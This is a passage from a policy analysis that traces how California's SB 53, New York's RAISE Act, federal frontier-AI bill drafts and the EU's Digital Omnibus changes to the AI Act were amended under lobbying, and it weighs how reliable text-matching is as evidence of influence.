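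The table also shows which changes the opponents failed to get. In July the committee gave developers 30 days to correct a first minor violation. The associations wanted 60, but the September text removed the correction period. They also failed to get more flexible reporting deadlines or a clear statement that developers are not responsible for models that others have substantially modified. Their formal position remained "oppose unless amended", although the staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

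A second opposition letter shows how automatic matching can mislead. In July the Chamber of Progress, another technology association, objected to SB 53's "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold". SB 53 had no such threshold, but SB 1047 did, so the association had probably reused an old argument. The committee then added a threshold of exactly $100 million in annual revenue to SB 53. A program that looked for shared figures could link the letter to this amendment, although the letter objected to a different rule from SB 1047.

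The staff's list also leaves out changes that made the bill stricter. The September text required large developers to review their frameworks every year and explicitly required them to comply with those frameworks. A researcher who coded only the thirteen listed changes would make the amendments look more one-sided than they were.

### What the bill's supporters obtained

Much of the pressure for SB 53 came from safety groups. Besides the three sponsors, the supporters included the Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research, several labour unions and the University of California. Secure AI Project's letter, for example, cited recommendations from the governor's own experts and explained which part of the bill carried out each one, which made the bill harder for Newsom to reject.

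The supporters' letters need as careful a reading as the opponents'. The Senate Rules Committee's floor analysis (2025) still reprinted Secure AI Project's praise for the Attorney General's power to update the definition of a large developer, although the September 5 amendments had already removed that power. Anyone comparing this letter with the final bill would have to record that the supporters won this request in July and then lost it.

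Anthropic also backed the bill. It wrote that SB 53 relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts", and that the requirements would formalise what it and other leading companies already did. It also argued that without a law, competition could tempt companies to cut back their safety programmes. A company can sincerely want safety rules and also benefit when those rules require its rivals to match its existing practices.

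SB 53 gave Anthropic much of what the SB 1047 drafters had refused. The new bill allowed 15 days for most incident reports, didn't require identity checks on cloud customers, dropped the catch-all category of harm, excluded lawful federal activity and had narrower whistleblower rules. These changes don't prove that Anthropic's 2024 letter had an effect, since other companies had made similar complaints and the veto and the working group came in between.

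But SB 53 left out the part that Anthropic had called the core of its 2024 proposal, which was liability for developers whose poor safety protocols contributed to a catastrophe. The two bills enforced their rules very differently:

| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
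| When fines apply | After harm or an imminent threat to public safety | After a violation, even if nobody is in danger |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Independent audits | Annual | None |

Under SB 1047, the maximum fine for a first violation involving a model that cost $100 million in computing would have been $10 million, ten times the limit in SB 53. SB 53 is also much weaker on liability and audits, but it is stronger than the August version of SB 1047 on early enforcement, because it lets the state fine a large developer that ignores its own framework before anyone is harmed. Other bills have since addressed liability, and legislators in New York and Congress have used some of SB 53's wording.

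The Assembly passed the bill by 45 votes to 7 on September 12, and Newsom signed it later that month. Under the final law, companies do not need to write a separate transparency report if they already publish the information in a system card, the document that describes a new model (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). CalChamber had asked for a similar provision in July.

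### Who counts as a whistleblower

Opponents and supporters of SB 53 were still arguing about whistleblower protections when the bill reached its last committee. The July version protected all of a large developer's employees, as well as contractors, freelancers and unpaid advisers who worked on catastrophic risk. It also protected outside firms that assessed such risks. The September version removed the contractors, and the committee's staff pointed out that this left out auditors and red-teamers (outsiders who test a model by trying to make it misbehave).

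CalChamber's July letter objected to defining contractors as "employees" because that could cause confusion about their status under employment law. It suggested a new term, "covered person", that would include both groups. The September text went further than this request by introducing the term "covered employee" and leaving contractors out. Anthropic had asked for contractors to be removed from SB 1047 the year before, but there is no public sign that it repeated the request for SB 53.

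Another change in the drafts is missing from the staff's list of thirteen. A "covered employee" is now someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer with other duties who discovers a danger is not covered. The danger also has to be "specific and substantial", whereas the July version protected anyone with reasonable cause to believe the company's activities posed a catastrophic risk. CalChamber had complained that too many people would qualify, so this change probably matters more to its members than the removal of contractors.

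In September, CalChamber and two other associations argued that the bill shouldn't have its own whistleblower rules. They wrote that California already protects employees who report violations of the law, and that separate rules for one industry would cause confusion. The main reason for going further, which the governor's working group had given, is that a company might release a model in breach of its own safety policy, and this could be dangerous without being illegal.

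SB 53 somewhat weakened that argument. It requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so breaking one violates state law, and California's general whistleblower law should protect any employee who reports it. SB 53's own whistleblower rules matter most when a danger breaks no law, for example because the company's framework doesn't cover it. In that case they protect a member of the safety team, but not an engineer outside that team or a contractor who tested the model.

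## Wording shared by California, New York and federal AI bills

Less than six months after Governor Newsom signed SB 53, New York replaced its law on frontier models with one taken largely from California's. In October 2026, a leaked draft showed that Anthropic had also used SB 53's thresholds in a federal bill. Some of the wording is identical, but its effect depends on the rules around it and on what it replaced.

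### How New York replaced its law

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 53, the act drew on the vetoed SB 1047, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains, but it kept more of that bill. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) reports that it applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models. These developers had to write a safety protocol and could not release a model if releasing it would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025).

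Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, on the understanding that the legislature would pass a second bill to change it, known in New York as a chapter amendment. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the Senate version, S. 8828, on January 8, 2026 (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The second chamber passed the amendment on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced the whole June article with a new one, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

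This procedure can easily mislead anyone who compares drafts by computer. In December Hochul signed the same text the legislature had passed in June, so an edit count would be zero, even though she had already agreed to replace nearly all of it. The changes appear under a different bill number in next year's session.

The table compares the two New York texts with SB 53. The last column codes the change within New York.

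| Rule | RAISE, June 2025 | RAISE, 2026 | SB 53 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban | No ban | Weaker |
| Who has the full duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million | Same as RAISE, 2026 | Mixed |
| Short public report on each new model | None | Required | Required | Stronger |
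| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at imminent risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Stronger |
| Theft of a model | Counts as an incident if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Counts only if it leads to death or injury | Same as RAISE, 2026 | Weaker |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million | Weaker |
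| Agency power to add reporting duties | None | A new state office has it | None | Stronger |
| Filing that names the developer's main owners | None | At least every two years | None | Stronger |

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes the final law as mostly California's text with several important RAISE provisions preserved. This matches the bills, in which the definitions, the ten topics that a developer's safety framework must cover, the contents of the short report and the exception for false statements made in good faith follow California's SB 53 almost word for word. New York left out SB 53's whistleblower rules and kept its own exemption for university research.

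One small edit made the borrowed text stricter. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they "approach" each of the ten topics, while the New York State Senate's text requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each one. A developer that publishes only general principles would have more trouble meeting New York's version, but the edit changes only three words, too few to meet most cutoffs based on edit counts.

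New York's 72-hour deadline starts when a developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. SB 1047 and the June RAISE text both had that phrase and the 72-hour limit, but SB 53 has neither. New York has therefore adopted a deadline from a California bill that Newsom vetoed, though it now applies to a narrower set of incidents.

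The fines probably come from SB 1047 as well, though a search for shared phrases would miss the connection. SB 1047 limited fines to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. At the bill's $100 million minimum, those limits are $10 million and $30 million, exactly the June figures. The 2026 text cuts them to $1 million and $3 million, which matches SB 53's limit for a first violation but keeps the threefold increase for later ones.

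Comparing the wording of the two texts might also produce a false match. The most important sentence in the June text banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. The new text has a similar-looking sentence that forbids large developers to "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in New York, but only if they have not filed their disclosure statement or paid their share of the new office's costs. This ban does not depend on how dangerous the model is.

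### Industry pressure and uniform rules

There is little public evidence of why New York made these changes. Hochul explained them in a memorandum when she signed the bill, objecting that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry, which the bill's sponsors resisted.

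Hochul's reason explains some of the changes. SB 53 was more detailed than the June text about what developers had to publish, and "unreasonable risk" was probably the vaguest standard in the June text. But a lack of detail doesn't explain why the maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million, since the figures are equally specific.

Andrews' account is evidence that industry pressed for weaker rules and that the rules became weaker. Any claim that the pressure caused a particular change is an inference. To test it, a researcher would need the companies' requests and the drafts that the governor's office exchanged with the sponsors between June and December.

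When New York borrowed from SB 53, it also adopted concessions that industry had already won in California. New York's law now has SB 53's exemptions for publicly accessible information and lawful federal activity, which CalChamber and its allies had requested in their California letter. A program that compared that letter with the New York text would find these requests granted, even if the associations never raised them in New York. Any influence they had on this wording could have come entirely through their lobbying in California.

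New York's officials may also have wanted the same rules as California. A developer that sells in both states would otherwise have to write two frameworks with different definitions and prepare two kinds of report. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* notes that the amendments would leave two of the largest states with mostly converging rules. Newsom had called SB 53 a blueprint for other states. Copying it also saved New York the work of drafting and gave it a text that Newsom had been willing to sign despite his wariness of SB 1047.

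A wish for uniformity explains the matching wording better than it explains the weaker rules. The two states could have matched at a stricter level, but California's law already existed, so New York could match it quickly only by moving towards it. Uniformity doesn't explain the 72 hours, the higher fines for repeat violations or the new office. Those differences suggest that the sponsors won some of what they wanted by bargaining. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment delayed the law to 2027, which also gave companies more time.

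### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

Congress could replace much of this state law. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). It covered transparency, incident reports, whistleblowers and independent verification of frontier models, and included three years of preemption (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it preempted state laws so broadly. In July the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill based on the draft.

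On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft of another federal bill, which Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Under the draft, as described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill would have 72 hours from the end of their assessment to tell the department. New York's law also sets a 72-hour deadline, but it applies to a different party and starts from a different event.

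Under Anthropic's leaked draft bill, the government could have blocked a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have had to ask a federal court for the order. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the draft would have barred every other agency and official from suspending a model. The draft would also have overridden some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, while leaving child-safety and civil-rights laws in place.

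Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act and found it weaker in several ways:

- **Evaluators.** The FRONTIER Act sets requirements for them. Under Anthropic's draft they could certify themselves, and Bullock warned that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits.
- **Blocking.** The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, now at the advocacy group Encode, noted that the draft did not tell it to consider the harm from leaving the model available.
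- **Preemption.** Both bills would override state frontier laws such as SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315. Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.
- **Updating.** The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could make the rules stricter.

Hashim also said the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, containment failures and automated AI research. A coder would therefore have to score the two bills provision by provision, as with drafts of a single bill.

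The draft also differed from what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued publicly. In a June essay quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wrote that the release of frontier models "should be blocked or reversed" if they fell short of high safety standards. Under his approach a model could be blocked for failing a test, whereas the draft would require the government to persuade a judge that a disaster was imminent. Hertel-Fernandez's argument that leaked model bills reveal more than public statements seems to fit this case, though Amodei later said he hadn't read the draft.

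### Four definitions of catastrophe

The table shows the definitions in the state laws. The last column shows Politico's description of the test in Anthropic's draft for blocking a model.

| Element | SB 53, 2025 | RAISE, June 2025 | RAISE, 2026 | Anthropic's draft, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Damage | More than $1 billion | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
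| Kind of risk | Foreseeable and material | Unreasonable (in the ban on release) | Foreseeable and material | Foreseeable and imminent |
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | The same four | The same four | Biological |
| Other harmful acts | Cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight | Most serious crimes, if the model acts without meaningful human intervention | Same as SB 53 | Cyberattack |
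| Loss of control | The model evades its developer or user | Not listed separately | Same as SB 53 | The model evades its developer's controls |
| Main use of the definition | Sets what developers assess and report | Also sets which models they cannot release | Sets what developers assess and report | Sets what the government must prove to block a model |

SB 53 and the 2026 RAISE text match word for word, apart from how they write the numbers. Both list the same three exclusions in the same order. Because the match is so long and SB 53 was signed first, the RAISE text was almost certainly copied from SB 53.

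The June RAISE definition shares much less with SB 53. Its best-matching passage refers to "the creation or use of" the four kinds of weapon, where SB 53 has "the creation or release of" them. The two passages have eleven matching words and one mismatch, which gives a score of 31 under the weights Linder and colleagues used for state bills, well below their threshold of 100. Even this match is poor evidence that one bill copied the other, because SB 1047 listed the same weapons and both bills drew on it.

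Anthropic has confirmed that its draft descends from SB 53. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who wrote that the threshold was "pulled directly from existing standards in California law". The figures of 50 people and $1 billion do match. But by Politico's account, the draft left out three of SB 53's four kinds of weapon and its list of violent and financial crimes, and replaced "material" with "imminent".

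The last change matters most because a model that could help someone build a biological weapon poses a material risk as soon as it is available, but a court might not call the risk imminent until somebody was trying to build one. In its 2024 letter on SB 1047, Anthropic wanted the state to step in before any harm occurred in only a few cases, including an imminent catastrophic risk. The 2026 draft is therefore consistent with a position Anthropic had held for two years, whatever the source of the draft's numbers.

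Direction coding gives different results for the same definition because each legislature started from a different text. In California, SB 53's final definition was narrower than the July draft's because it no longer covered a model that merely helped a human hacker. In New York, the same sentence mostly widened the definition. It halved the casualty threshold, added loss of control and dropped several conditions that had applied when a human used the model to cause harm, though it also shortened the list of crimes and added SB 53's three exclusions. New York's law still became weaker overall on dangerous models, because the legislature removed the release ban that relied on the old definition.

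Anthropic's federal draft uses the borrowed numbers to limit when the government can act, whereas SB 53 uses them to determine which risks a company has to examine and disclose. Even a limited power to block models would be a gain over a federal law that contains none. Calvin compared the draft with existing law, including the powers of state courts, and concluded that it "likely makes it harder than under existing law" to get an order blocking a model. Both comparisons are reasonable, and they differ largely because of the preemption clause.

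### Anthropic's promise to revise the draft

Cimino defended the draft, saying it put Anthropic's published policy framework into legal language because congressional offices had asked to see it that way. He said it left out some of what the company wanted. He argued that the power to block a model was substantial and open to abuse, and that courts could act quickly, as they can on urgent workplace dangers. He also agreed that it was probably time to re-evaluate the thresholds.

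Mowshowitz found the workplace comparison unconvincing. He pointed out that under the federal workplace safety law, the government can get a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He also thought some mistakes with frontier models could be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards. This is a strong objection to the draft's procedure, since a court that had to decide every question afresh could take longer than an emergency allows. It doesn't address Anthropic's worry about abuse, although a quick hearing after the takedown might.

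According to Hashim, Cimino conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough". He promised to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. Even with those changes, the draft could have overridden state rules on disclosure and incident reporting, where he still favoured common federal standards.

Amodei went further in December. He had just proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), including mandatory testing and evaluators who work inside AI companies. In a later post on X, he promised that Anthropic would support all five, with federal preemption mainly as a floor that let states set stricter rules. 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) published a full Chinese translation of the post. Amodei admitted that the October text was too broad on preemption and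 that Anthropic should not have made it look like a complete bill. He called it a quick attempt to be practical and contrasted it with SB 1047, where he had written much of the company's letter himself.

He still defended the use of courts, arguing that an agency that can block models at will may become careless and approve too much, while one that has to justify its decisions to a judge is often more rigorous. This may be true of routine approvals, but the October draft did not provide for any. The department would have gone to court only to stop a model, so a heavy burden of proof could have discouraged it from acting without making it more careful about what it let through.

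The post also complicates the claim that Anthropic took its threshold from California. Amodei wrote that the company had prepared a stronger draft before SB 53 took shape, and that the draft became one of the inputs to that bill. So some of the California wording in the federal draft may have come from Anthropic. The figure of 50 casualties probably did not, since the Assembly privacy committee had lowered it from 100 in July 2025.

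Amodei also credited Anthropic with a key role in passing the Illinois law, which he considers the strongest in the country. According to Hashim, the October draft would have overridden that law, among others. Cimino had promised new preemption wording, but by December Amodei was unsure whether Anthropic would draft legislative text again. He thought an informal framework that members of Congress could use to write their own bills might work better. That would leave much less shared wording for researchers to find.

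## The EU Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act, 2025 to 2026

The EU started rewriting its AI Act before the rules on high-risk systems had taken effect. On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several digital laws. One part, the Digital Omnibus on AI, covered the AI Act, and another covered data protection. To justify the AI changes, the Commission mainly argued that delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities had made the Act harder to comply with than expected.

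In January 2026, two campaign groups compared the whole package with what technology companies had asked for. Only the Commission's proposal existed then, so the later drafts show which of the changes the groups had linked to companies became law.

### From proposal to law

The Council's presidency circulated its second compromise text on AI on February 18, 2026. The European Parliament's two lead committees set out their amendments in *Report on the proposal for a regulation* (2026), dated March 19. Negotiators had hoped for a deal in late April but disagreed about AI in products that already have their own safety laws, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They reached a deal on May 7, as Fazlioglu reports in *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

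Parliament approved the result on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council approved it on June 29. The European Union published the final regulation on July 24, and it entered into force three days later.

| Subject | AI Act, 2024 | Commission, November 2025 | Council draft, February 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
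|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk duties | August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, August 2027 for regulated products | 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirms that standards or other support are ready, but no later than December 2027 and August 2028 | December 2027 and August 2028 | Same as the Council draft |
| Registering systems that providers exempt from the high-risk rules | Required | Not required | Required, with less information | Required, with less information |
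| Using sensitive data to correct bias | Providers of high-risk systems, if "strictly necessary" | Providers and users of any AI system or model, if "necessary" | The same groups, if "strictly necessary" | Same as the Council draft |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Governments and the Commission encourage companies | Much the same as the Commission | Companies must support it, but need not guarantee any level |
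| AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent | No specific ban | No specific ban | No specific ban | Banned, with conditions |

The final text is weaker than the 2024 Act on the first four subjects, but stricter than the Commission's proposal on the second, third and fourth.

### Pairing demands with proposed text

*Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, quotes or describes the new text of eight of the Commission's changes and places one or more lobbying requests beneath each. Most of the requests came from responses to the Commission's consultation, and others from letters and position papers, including some in the German parliament's lobby register.

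The table sorts the pairs by how well they match. CCIA, DigitalEurope, Dot Europe and ITI are trade associations that represent large technology companies.

| Commission's change | Request | Match |
|---|---|---|
| No registration for systems that providers exempt | Dot Europe: the same | Same aim, and no new wording to compare because the Commission deleted a paragraph |
| Later start for high-risk duties | CCIA and DigitalEurope: at least 12 months after standards are ready | Similar mechanism, different terms |
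| Sensitive data for correcting bias in all AI | Google and ITI: the same | Same aim, but the shared phrases come from the 2024 Act |
| Websites can measure their own audience without consent | Google: the same exemption, among others | Same specific aim, different wording |
| Data count as personal only for those able to identify the person | DigitalEurope: much the same for coded data | Close in meaning, few shared words |
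| Companies can train AI on personal data as a "legitimate interest" | CCIA and DigitalEurope: the same | Same aim and legal term, which the GDPR already used |
| Companies can refuse a request for personal data that abuses the right of access | Google: refuse requests that take disproportionate effort | Long shared passage from the GDPR, but different new grounds |
| More room for fully automated decisions | Insurance Europe: allow them with safeguards | Same general aim |

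Google sent the German government a rewritten version of Article 12(5) of the GDPR, covering requests for access to personal data. Much of it is identical to the Commission's text because both started from the existing article, so a computer comparison would rank it as the best match. But the additions share no distinctive phrase. Google added a clause about the cost and effort of answering requests, while the Commission added one about people who use the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data.

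In the pair on bias, the campaign groups correctly say that the change extends the use of sensitive data to all AI systems, but the paragraph they quote applies only to high-risk systems. The extension was in the next paragraph. A reader who checked only the quotation would find no match with Google's request on the main point.

They describe the delay as a postponement of almost a year and a half, but miss the best evidence for their case. The Commission had also proposed tying the start date to the availability of standards and other support, much as CCIA and DigitalEurope had asked. That request is more distinctive than one for more time, which almost any company facing a new law would want. Even so, standards really were late, and tying the start date to their publication is an obvious solution that officials could have thought of themselves.

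### What the insurers wanted

The most careful attribution in the analysis by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concerns Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions a computer makes without human involvement. The Commission proposed allowing such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, even if a person could have made them. The two groups concluded that "it was mainly insurance sector lobbying that was decisive", though they expected technology companies to benefit too.

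To its credit, the analysis includes a finding that doesn't fit its title. The comparison partly supports its argument, since Insurance Europe asked for fewer restrictions, whereas CCIA had complained only that several laws define automated decisions in overlapping ways. Insurers and banks also had a clear motive, because a 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice had limited their use of automated credit scores. This shows that the insurers wanted the change more than CCIA did, but not that their lobbying decided the matter. The analysis doesn't explain how the Commission reached its decision.

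### Requests missing from the comparison

The analysis cannot show how successful the companies were, because the campaign groups chose requests that matched the Commission's proposals and did not count those it refused. The Commission refused even some of the requests they quote, including DigitalEurope's call to abolish the registration of all AI systems along with the databases, and Meta's call to pause the implementation and enforcement of the whole Act. The campaign groups still describe the Commission's registration proposal as "completely in line" with the positions of DigitalEurope and Dot Europe.

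Many of the consultation responses were public, so a researcher could have run a fuller test by listing every request in DigitalEurope's response, recording whether the Commission granted it, and doing the same for consumer groups, small businesses and governments. Germany, for example, submitted a position paper in October 2025, about four weeks before the proposal. If most of the others had also asked for a delay, the match with DigitalEurope's request would be weak evidence of its influence.

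The campaign groups also report that the digital industry's annual lobbying budget rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million, and that Meta had met far-right members of Parliament 38 times in the current term. These figures don't help explain any particular clause, and some of the meetings took place in December, after the Commission published its proposal.

### Which matched changes survived

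Of the three AI Act changes in the analysis, one survived in a different form, one with stricter conditions, and the Council reversed most of the third. These outcomes are better evidence of how far the companies succeeded with governments and Parliament than of how much they influenced the Commission, which could have followed their advice and then failed to get the changes adopted.

The final regulation postpones the AI Act's high-risk duties by 16 months for listed uses and 12 months for regulated products. The Council gave companies the longest delay the Commission had proposed, but it fixed the dates instead of linking them to the readiness of standards. Companies therefore lost the guarantee that CCIA and DigitalEurope had wanted, and they will have to comply without standards if these are late again.

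Delaying the high-risk requirements also lets more systems avoid them. Under the Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the requirements take effect has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly, and the delay moves that cutoff. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in mid-2027 could keep selling the same model for years without meeting the requirements, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Raposo, a legal critic who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, underrates this effect in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), which calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels only bought itself more time. The campaign groups also missed it, describing the harm as an extra year or so without safeguards.

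**Registration.** The Commission wanted to end the registration of systems that providers exempt under Article 6(3). Providers would still have had to write down their assessment, and authorities could have asked to see it, so Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl slightly overstated the effect when they warned that the change would remove "any possibility of public oversight". Without a register, however, authorities would often not have known which companies to ask.

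The Council restored the duty by February, and its draft described registration as crucial for "market surveillance and public accountability". The final regulation contains the same phrase, which probably came from the Council's draft. Dot Europe did not get what it asked for, but the EU made a concession to industry in an annex by deleting two items from the registration form: the summary of why the provider considers the system exempt, and the list of countries where it is on sale. The final regulation therefore requires less disclosure than the 2024 Act.

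**Data on bias.** A company may need to know people's ethnicity or health to check whether its software treats them unfairly. The final text extends permission to use such data to all AI systems and models, which Google and ITI had sought. The Commission had also lowered the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary", but the final text restored the stricter wording. For systems that are not high-risk, it also limits the permission to biases that could endanger people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

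The EU's data protection authorities probably had some influence on the changes. They published a joint opinion on January 20, and the Council's February draft then moved closer to their position. Mondaq's briefing, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, reports that Parliament proposed stricter conditions in line with the opinion. This match is better evidence of influence than most of the industry pairs because governments cited the opinion by name in their comments on the draft.

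### Additions to the Commission's proposal

The largest addition was a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. From December 2, 2026, it applies to tools built for this purpose and to general image generators that can easily produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. The law was meant to reduce the burdens on developers of image models, but the ban gives them a new duty.

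Spain had pressed for a ban in the Council after users of the Grok chatbot spread such images. Parliament seems to have supplied some of the wording. One sentence in its March report, on the "urgent need" for a ban, reappears in the final regulation with one word replaced and one added. The sentence would score 49 with the weights Linder and colleagues used for state bills, below their threshold of 100. The match is still convincing because Parliament was one of the two institutions negotiating the text.

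The final regulation also gives the Commission's AI Office detailed powers over some AI systems, including those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office can inspect companies and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. This strengthens enforcement, although some large companies may prefer one regulator to 27 national ones.

Two other additions helped industry. The EU moved machinery out of the group of products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. The EU also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", so that software used only for convenience or efficiency does not count unless its failure would endanger people. Neither change was in the Council's February draft. Manufacturers probably benefit most, and an analysis of technology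 companies' requests would miss them.

### What governments asked for

The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) is a working paper, marked for a limited group of recipients, with comments from 21 governments. It names each government and often includes that government's preferred wording and reasons. The table compares some of these requests, including ones that failed, with the final text.

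| Government | Request in February 2026 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Require sensitive data to be "necessary", not "strictly necessary", for correcting bias | Refused |
| Sweden | End the duty to document why a system is exempt | Refused |
| France | Remove the new limits on using sensitive data in systems that are not high-risk | Refused |
| Ireland | Keep the countries where an exempt system is on sale in the register | Refused |
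| Belgium, Ireland and the Netherlands | Explain or illustrate why systems that are not high-risk need sensitive data | Granted, with an example about public permits |
| Estonia | Set out the AI Office's enforcement powers in the law itself | Largely granted |
| Slovenia | Keep a duty on companies to ensure that staff understand AI | Partly granted |
| Poland | Give existing AI systems no extra time to label generated content | Partly granted: four months instead of six |
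| Spain | Ban AI-generated sexual images made without consent | Granted, in different words |

Governments did not always defend the Act against the Commission, though these examples are a selection and don't give a success rate. Sweden wanted to loosen the duty to document exempt systems more than the Commission did, arguing that the duty was out of proportion to the risk. France argued that companies should look for bias in all their systems before it caused serious harm, so limits on the data they could use might leave people less protected. France's argument is reasonable and resembles Google's.

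The comments also show how small changes came about. Ireland complained that the February draft made only a vague remark about how rarely companies would need sensitive data for lower-risk systems, and gave no examples. The final version replaces the remark with an example. This change can't be attributed to Ireland alone, because Belgium and the Netherlands had also asked for more explanation, and all three governments were repeating advice from the data protection authorities.

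Austria objected that because the AI Act is a product safety law, customs officers and market inspectors could end up checking how companies handle sensitive data, a problem that none of the campaign groups' pairs would reveal. It wanted a separate, GDPR-based system of supervision for the new permission.

The working paper does not show who had lobbied the governments. Google had sent its proposals on data protection to the German government, and Dot Europe had written to the Danish government about sensitive data. Some of the governments' requests may therefore have originated with a company, while others, like Ireland's, came largely from a public authority.

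## Liability rules for AI harm in EU and US proposals

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies but gives people no right to compensation when an AI system harms them. Compensation depends on liability law. The European Commission tried to adapt that law to AI with two proposals on September 28, 2022. The revised Product Liability Directive became law in 2024, but the Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive in 2025. In the United States, Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect.

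### Fault, defects and proof

Suppose an app uses AI to recommend insulin doses, and it tells a woman with diabetes to take far too much. She ends up in hospital and wants the developer to pay. Her chances depend on the rules that apply:

- **Duty of care.** This is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm others. The developer probably owes one to the app's patients, so it has to test the app as a sensible developer would.
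- **Fault-based liability.** The developer pays only if it was careless. The woman might have to prove that it never tested the app on patients with kidney disease, and that this led to her overdose.
- **Strict liability.** The developer can owe compensation even if it was careful. Under EU product law, the woman has to prove that the app was defective, meaning less safe than people have a right to expect, and that the defect injured her.
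- **Burden of proof.** This determines who loses when nobody can establish what happened. If the burden is on the woman and no expert can explain the app's advice, she gets nothing. If the law reverses the burden, the developer pays unless it can prove that the app was not defective.

The AI Liability Directive dealt with fault-based claims, which mostly fall under national law. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) explains that the directive would have let courts order companies to hand over technical documents, even before anyone sued. If a claimant proved the developer's fault, a court could have presumed that the fault caused the injury, unless the developer showed otherwise. The Product Liability Directive replaces strict liability rules from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026.

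### The Product Liability Directive from proposal to law

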